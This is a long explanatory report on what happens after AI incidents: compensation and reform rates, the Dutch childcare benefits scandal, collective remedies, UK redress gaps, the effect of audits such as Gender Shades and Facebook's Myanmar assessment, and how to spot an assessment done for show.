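Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, all those with complete entries before December 2024. They developed ten categories of response from a sample of 200 incidents in which someone had responded with more than a statement. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to apply the categories to all 1,060 incidents, each of which can have several responses.

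| Goal | Share of incidents | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution of responsibility | 47% | Investigations (34%), lawsuits (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines, bans, prosecutions and dismissals (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 28% | Removal or recall (11%), design changes (11%), new laws or policies (7%), discontinuation (4%) |

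The labels make the responses look better than they were. "Acknowledgement" includes denials, such as Tesla releasing vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. "Remedy" consists mostly of punishment, and fines usually go to the state. Only compensation, provided in 65 incidents, went to the people harmed. The sums varied widely. A Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for the damage its autocomplete suggestions did to his reputation, while a background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief to people affected by inaccurate reports.

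Xiao and colleagues found that AI companies changed a system's design in 109 incidents and compensated someone in 53. They found almost no evidence that anyone had consulted the affected people about the response.

The true share of incidents with compensation could be higher, because the repository relies on public sources and companies often settle privately. It could also be lower, because GPT-4 Turbo matched the human labels for responses 87% of the time, and compensation is so rare that a few wrong labels per hundred incidents could change the total a great deal. The study counts an incident as compensated even if only one of many victims received money, and it can't show whether the money was enough.

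### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks the amounts later. For years the authority demanded the whole benefit back from parents who couldn't prove a small part of their costs. Many owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials treated them as fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a risk-scoring algorithm played "a leading role" in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used the algorithm from 2013 to select applications for manual checks, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but none of the money went to the parents.

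The model helps explain who came under suspicion, but not why suspicion ruined them. The tax authority read the law to mean that parents who couldn't account for everything were entitled to nothing, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used. The compensation scheme covers benefits from as early as 2005, eight years before the model. Even if the model had chosen parents at random, a missing receipt could still have cost them the whole benefit, and a more accurate model would mainly have changed which families the policy hit. "Leading role" is therefore too strong for the affair as a whole, although it may be fair for the discrimination.

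Almost 70,000 parents applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, however small the loss. The government also cancelled debts to public bodies, paid off many private debts and gave their children between €2,000 and €10,000 depending on age. Municipalities help families with housing, health and work. The scheme therefore offers most of the five forms of remedy. In 2020 the government set aside about €500 million for it, and within a few years the expected cost had passed €5 billion.

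The flat payment spared parents from proving every loss. But it was large enough to attract many people who turned out not to be victims, and staff had to check them all while the worst-affected families waited in the same queue. Staff might have shortened the queue by starting from the tax authority's records, but those records were poor. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

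The government's latest progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), says that nearly all the full assessments were finished before 2026. Delays now affect the extra compensation for parents who lost more than the standard amount. These parents can tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which works out a sum, or list their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the website can produce an offer within a month and SGH takes three times as long, yet four out of five parents choose SGH. They may care more about being heard than about speed, or they may expect more money from SGH, although both routes use the same principles.

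The government wants everyone entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027, but SGH is completing cases too slowly to meet that target. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), Moinat, a member of parliament, cited a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), SGH completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675, so the responsible minister has set up a taskforce. Those figures imply that about 10,000 cases need to be completed in the 15 months from October 2026. At 300 a month, the last parents would get their offer in the summer of 2029, more than eight years after the government resigned.

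The rules are still changing. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government sent parliament a bill that spells out the steps, deadlines and support, and gives parents abroad the same support terms as parents in the Netherlands. A government letter, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (1848.nl, 2026), covers measures for young people whom the authorities took from affected families. The state may also owe children more than the standard sums. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), three members of parliament asked the government in December about a court ruling that it is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

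An owner with a much smaller problem can still learn from the order in which the Dutch government acted. It promised money before it knew who the victims were or how many staff it would need, then added new schemes while the old ones were still running. A pilot with 100 families would have shown how long each case took.

### When the harm falls on a group

Some harms affect a whole community, but hardly anyone in it could prove a loss in court. The spread of bad Greenlandic, for example, harms everyone who speaks the language. Greenlandic is the main language of Greenland, which has about 57,000 people. People who didn't speak it filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine translations, many of them nonsense, and language models learn small languages partly from Wikipedia. In 2025 the Wikimedia movement's language committee agreed to close the edition at the request of the volunteer who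 ran it. Closing it stopped one source of errors but didn't give anyone better texts.

Misused Indigenous knowledge raises a similar problem. Copyright usually protects identifiable authors for a limited time, whereas a sacred design may be centuries old and belong to a clan. In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), an Australian court found that an Aboriginal artist had a duty to his people to protect a design, but didn't accept that his people shared ownership of the copyright. Article 11 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples fits such cases better than copyright does, though it isn't binding. Under it, states shall provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural and intellectual property taken without a people's consent, through means developed with that people.

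Collective remedies go to a group as a whole instead of being divided into individual claims. The best precedents for payment come from outside AI. After an Australian company imported carpets with copied Aboriginal designs, a court awarded the artists one joint sum in 1994 so that they could share it according to their own customs. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered a $600,000 community development fund for damage from logging on the Saramaka people's land. A three-member committee ran the fund. The Saramaka chose one member, the state chose another, and they chose the third jointly.

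Deletion is the nearest thing to restitution for data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models built with users' photos without proper consent. An Indigenous people could ask for the same. This is practical for a small model, but the developer of a large one would have to retrain it to be sure that the people's material no longer influenced it, and would probably offer a filter instead.

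A company can also pay to repair harm it has done to a language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers donated, under a licence meant to keep Māori in control of the data. This was the community's own project rather than a remedy, but a company could fund similar work after its chatbot had spread bad Hawaiian or Greenlandic. It could pay fluent speakers to correct published errors and write new texts. Community members may disagree about who should receive the money, so a committee like the Saramaka one should publish its spending and reserve a seat for someone outside the community's leadership.

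### Britain's missing route to a remedy

People can't seek a remedy for a harm they don't know about. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' September 2026 report concentrated on the rights to privacy, equality and an effective remedy. It found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates the work, which leaves gaps where victims can't get redress. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) attributes this to too little openness about how organisations use AI in decisions and a lack of effective ways to challenge those decisions.

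The courts offer only a partial remedy. Chatham House notes that victims can already sue for negligence or challenge a public body's decision. But English judges typically ask whether the decision-maker considered the right factors, and that test is hard to apply to a system that works by statistical inference.

The Committee wants a law that makes organisations disclose when they use AI with significant effects on people and explain fully what they use it for (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). It also wants one independent body where anyone can raise a concern, with the power to punish wrongdoing. Disclosure matters most because every other step depends on it. A single body would save victims from working out which regulator is responsible. Punishment alone would repeat the pattern that Xiao and colleagues found, so the new body should also be able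 to order a system's owner to find everyone affected and reopen their cases.

The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared, according to the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the campaign group Open Rights Group posted on 1 December. Before the report came out, Lloyd (2026), a government minister, had told Parliament in *Digital Technology* that Britain already complies with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act. That Act lets people take public bodies to court, but normally only within a year of the event, and a claimant may need longer to find out that a model selected her case.

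## Whether assessments change what owners do

Few researchers have checked whether owners correct their systems because of an assessment. A good test would compare a system before and after its assessment, and with similar systems that nobody had assessed. The follow-up to Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo, comes closest. In the audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that the programs of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested them later that year, the error rates had fallen to between 1.5% and 17%. The programs of Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had tested earlier, had error rates of 31% and 22.5%. Those two may also have improved since the first audit, but the gap between the two groups suggests that public criticism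 contributed to the audited programs' improvement.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes other successes. Twitter acknowledged a problem with the program that cropped users' photos and stopped using it for most image previews. In the Netherlands, audits showed that the student finance agency DUO had used a discriminatory risk profile to select students for grant checks, and affected students obtained redress. But DUO had used the profile from 2012 to 2023. Success stories are a biased sample, because an audit that changes nothing rarely becomes well known. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* says that audits rarely achieve the accountability they aim for.

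### What 480 incidents show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, treated AI incidents as stress tests of regulation. If owners monitor their systems and report failures, news about those failures should contain evidence of this. The researchers started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept the 1,123 that dated from 2020 to 2026 and concerned the governance of AI in use. They then removed deliberate misuse and misinformation, which left 568 records, and scams, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, which left 480.

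A program then searched the news reports and the database's fields for signs that owners had met obligations in the EU AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. For example, it counted words such as "recall" or "suspension" as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system. It rated each incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking evidence.

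| Obligation | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system after launch | AI Act, Article 72 | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Report serious incidents | AI Act, Article 73 | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents it would cover |
| Monitor risks continuously | NIST | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspend or remove a failing system | NIST | Evidence in 57.5% |
| Assess data protection risks in advance | GDPR, Article 35 | Evidence in 0.4% |

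These figures suggest how often the rules would have had something to correct, but they don't measure how often owners broke the law. Neither AI Act obligation applied yet when the study appeared in May 2026, and NIST's framework is voluntary. The figures also depend on what journalists write about. Owners seldom publish data protection assessments, so the 0.4% is weak evidence of how many exist. The study's list of obligations and search methods also omits Article 35, so readers can't tell how the program looked for it.

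The 57.5% figure is probably too high. It is more than double the share of incidents with a removal or restriction in either Xiao and colleagues' study or *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. The samples differ, but a keyword search may also count a call for suspension as an actual suspension.

Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on a different result. Owners' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. The program found full or partial compliance with the monitoring obligation in 87.5% of those 24, against 5.3% of the rest. The researchers suggest that owners who can make only one improvement should start with monitoring. But the argument is partly circular, because the monitoring score depended on two things, one of which was how the incident came to light. An incident detected by monitoring was therefore almost certain to count as monitored. The researchers also acknowledge that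 owners whose monitoring detected incidents may be better run in other ways. Monitoring is still worth doing, but this result doesn't show that it leads to corrections.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked at 962 incidents and found a public response from whoever had allegedly built or used the system in 48 of them. The database's editors began recording responses only in 2023, but the share among new incidents since then is still only 5.8%. Knowing who was responsible didn't seem to make a response more likely, since many incidents involving large technology companies brought few formal responses or none. The researchers also found tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

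### Audits that nobody can read

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted the published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty in a decade, and only ten to fifteen under their strictest definition. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

Eticas completed two audits that were never published. It delivered one, of the child-welfare model, in March 2020. The other, from 2020 and 2021, examined a national system that matches job seekers with vacancies. Eticas can't say whether anyone followed its advice on the child-welfare model, and assumes the model is still scoring children. By contrast, the authors say the published audit of Robot Laura informed the system's owner and a regional policy programme, but they don't report any change to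 Robot Laura itself. The comparison therefore shows that publication lets outsiders learn from an audit, but not that it leads to corrections.

Between 2022 and 2026 Eticas also carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with the German development agency GIZ. The developers cooperated, and many of the fixes were cheap because the systems were new. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photos, Eticas advised balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before releasing them. But teams gained no certificate, funding or advantage in public tenders for following all the advice, and the arrangement included no penalty for ignoring it. The paper doesn't report how many recommendations the teams adopted.

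The authors disclose that they are auditors writing partly about their own market. Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. Their main proposal, that funders should require independent evaluation, would bring work to firms like theirs. The count is fairly trustworthy because they name most of the cases, and anyone who knows of others can correct it. Their claims that audits are cheap and always find something useful need more caution.

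### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2018 Facebook commissioned BSR to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) says that Facebook paid for the work and that BSR kept editorial control.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Mobile access spreads rapidly, and Facebook becomes the main source of news |
| 2015–2017 | Local activists repeatedly warn Facebook, some of them at its Californian headquarters, that people are using it to incite violence |
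| From August 2017 | The army attacks the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 650,000 flee the country |
| May–September 2018 | BSR carries out the assessment |
| August 2018 | UN investigators publish their first findings, and Facebook bans the army chief |
| November 2018 | Facebook publishes the whole assessment |

BSR started its assessment for Facebook about three months before UN investigators found genocide, but years after the first warnings and months after most of the Rohingya had fled. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, a Harvard paper by Latonero and Agarwal (2021), wrongly says that Facebook commissioned the assessment after the UN findings.

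BSR recommended, among other things, that Facebook adopt a company-wide human rights policy, more strictly enforce its rules on content that could lead to violence, add staff who understood Myanmar, and preserve evidence. Allison-Hope of BSR wrote in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* that carrying out the recommendations mattered far more than the assessment, and looked forward to updates on progress.

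Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, admitted on Facebook's behalf that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough". The company did hire more reviewers who spoke Burmese, and an update to Facebook (2018), its statement on the assessment, says it later gave UN investigators data it had preserved. It adopted a human rights policy in 2021. It's hard to credit the assessment with all of this, because some of the work had begun before BSR finished, and the ban on the army chief followed the UN findings, as Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) points out.

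Latonero and Agarwal criticize BSR most for not examining News Feed, the system that ranks posts partly by how much attention they are likely to attract, and for not discussing the decades of state persecution of the Rohingya. BSR concluded that Facebook had neither caused nor contributed to human rights harm. The company's corrections accordingly dealt with moderators and rules, not the ranking system. In 2022 Amnesty International's *Myanmar* concluded instead that Facebook's algorithms had promoted hatred and that its parent company, by then called Meta, had "substantially contributed" to the harm. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to a harm should help to remedy it. Meta declined to answer questions about Amnesty's report, according to Arab News, and said that the 2018 assessment still helped guide its work in Myanmar.

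Facebook's moderation of hate speech in Myanmar remains weak. For Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), a monitoring group examined 232 Facebook posts containing hate speech and tested the platform's reporting and appeal systems. More than a third of the posts it reported were still online after a month, according to DVB's *Meta’s moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026). The group found the posts itself and there is no comparable test from 2018, so this result doesn't show whether moderation has improved or worsened.

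Survivors haven't obtained a remedy in court either. QOSHE's *US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta* (2026) reports that an American appeals court ruled for Meta in April 2026. The two women who brought the case have asked the full court to rehear it, and Meta opposes the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. In November the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide. But the court has no jurisdiction over companies, as Solomon (2026) explains in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*

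### Signs of an assessment done for show

An outsider can often recognise a hollow assessment from a few documents.

| Sign | Document to request | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Late timing | The dated decision to launch or expand the system, and the date the assessment began | Which decisions were still open when the team started? |
| Narrow scope | The assessor's instructions, with a list of what they exclude | Who excluded these parts, and could one of them be causing the harm? |
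| No power to stop the system | The rule that says who can suspend it | When did an assessment last delay, restrict or end a system here? |
| No publication | The contract with the assessor | Who decides on publication, and must they decide before seeing the findings? |
| No follow-up | A list of the recommendations, each with a responsible person, a deadline and its current status | Which recommendations did you reject, and what test shows that the others worked? |

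Seeing the documents is important because assurances are easy to give. Amnesty International (2025) alleges that Meta opposed shareholder proposals for better human rights monitoring between 2015 and 2017 by falsely claiming that it already evaluated these issues sufficiently. A certificate of compliance isn't enough either. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) found that an audit of software that interprets DNA evidence could comply with the relevant standard without achieving what the standard's creators intended.

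Any one of these signs is weak evidence on its own. Facebook published BSR's Myanmar assessment in full, but the assessment came late and did not cover the ranking system. The child-welfare audit was thorough, but the public never saw it. Amsterdam ignored early objections to Smart Check but later used its power to stop it. Follow-up deserves the most weight because it is the only item in the table that shows whether the owner corrected anything.

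### Who could make owners act

Independent auditors have less reason than an owner's staff to hide a fault. But *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors often can't get the data they need and that people disagree about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Amnesty International, for example, couldn't complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it was denied access. An owner that chooses and pays the auditor can also narrow the questions the auditor asks. It would be better if a regulator or funder chose the auditor and set the scope, and the owner paid.

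Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this as fewer than 5% of "covered employers". But employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke the law.

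For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits. They knew of no public register, and some new audits had replaced the previous year's at the same web address. The law sets no pass mark, and missing data can hide a problem. If a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But if another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women, of whom the tool selected 40, the true ratio is 0.77, which fails the rule.

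Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these audits. Publishing the audits helps job seekers mainly through journalists, researchers and lawyers, who need a central register, a standard format, old versions of the audits, and a stated reason whenever an employer claims an exemption.

Funders can make independent evaluation and publication conditions of a grant or loan without waiting for a new law. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder of AI in developing countries that does so. But funders also want their projects to look successful. The institution that funded the child-welfare model prompted its audit, but the findings stayed secret. The contract therefore has to set the terms of publication before the audit starts. These conditions don't affect companies that pay for their own AI.

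Regulators and courts can compel access and order a correction. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups challenged a face recognition system that the police could legally use only to find listed fugitives. Court-ordered examinations showed in 2022 that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list, and a court ruled the system unconstitutional. This case links scrutiny to correction more clearly than any of Eticas's audits does. But it took a lawsuit. Regulators can be slow, as Ofcom's investigation of X shows, and they can't examine every system. The most promising arrangement is to use publication and funders' conditions to reveal likely problems, and to have a regulator with access investigate them and order changes.

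### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

Owners object that independent assessments are expensive. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that their own were small projects with modest budgets, but they give no prices and say that long experience keeps their costs down. A city can afford the €35,000 that Amsterdam spent on outside consultants for Smart Check, but a small charity perhaps could not. The sensible response is to match the depth of the assessment to the possible harm, as HUDERIA's triage does.

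The objection about confidentiality is partly right. A full report may contain trade secrets or personal data, or identify people who criticised a repressive government. After its Myanmar assessment, Facebook published only executive summaries of its assessments in Cambodia, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. BSR's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook In Cambodia* (2020) says the Cambodian assessment produced 22 recommendations and that Facebook published its response to them. A summary can be enough for the public if a regulator may read the full report and check that the owner hasn't left out the worst findings. Keeping the whole assessment secret is much harder to justify. Galdon Clavell and Magaard were able to describe the main faults of the child-welfare model without naming the country, though families there still don't know that the findings concern them.

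Owners also fear that publication will help people game the system, for example by showing fraudsters what a model looks for, but they can publish error rates for each group without revealing the model's variables or thresholds. Owners can game an assessment too. Gerchick and colleagues cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the most favourable results. As a possible remedy, owners could register the thresholds and comparison groups for an assessment with a regulator in advance, as researchers do with clinical trials. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials in which the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before mandatory registration to 8% afterwards, though other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall.

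### Using AI to write the assessment

AI tools can reduce the cost of an assessment by searching records, summarising interviews and drafting text. In BIICL's *No Walkovers*, Rowena Rodrigues expects this to become standard practice but warns that a tool may miss harms nobody has documented, invent facts, or drop the views of a small group because they look statistically insignificant. Tools also shouldn't be used to decide whose concerns matter most.

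Rodrigues proposes a "human-in-command" approach. A person with human rights expertise sets the scope and criteria, takes part in every stage rather than only approving a finished draft, and can reject anything the AI tool produces. The team should record which tools and versions it used and for what, which harms the AI identified, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers agreed, and what they decided. Periodic reviews then check how often people overruled the tool, how many harms it missed or wrongly reported, and what affected people complained about.

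These proposals are sensible, but Rodrigues doesn't report a test of them. If reviewers rarely overrule the tool, it could mean that the tool is accurate or that the reviewers are inattentive. Planting a few errors in the drafts would show which, as it does with clerks who check a chatbot's grades. The expert should also list the likely harms before reading the tool's list, since people who see a plausible list first tend to stop looking for other harms.

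AI also makes it easier to produce an assessment for show. A long, polished report used to be some evidence that people had spent time on the work, but an owner can now generate one in an afternoon without speaking to anyone. Readers should therefore give more weight to evidence that AI can't supply, such as dated interview notes that participants have confirmed and test results from before and after a correction.
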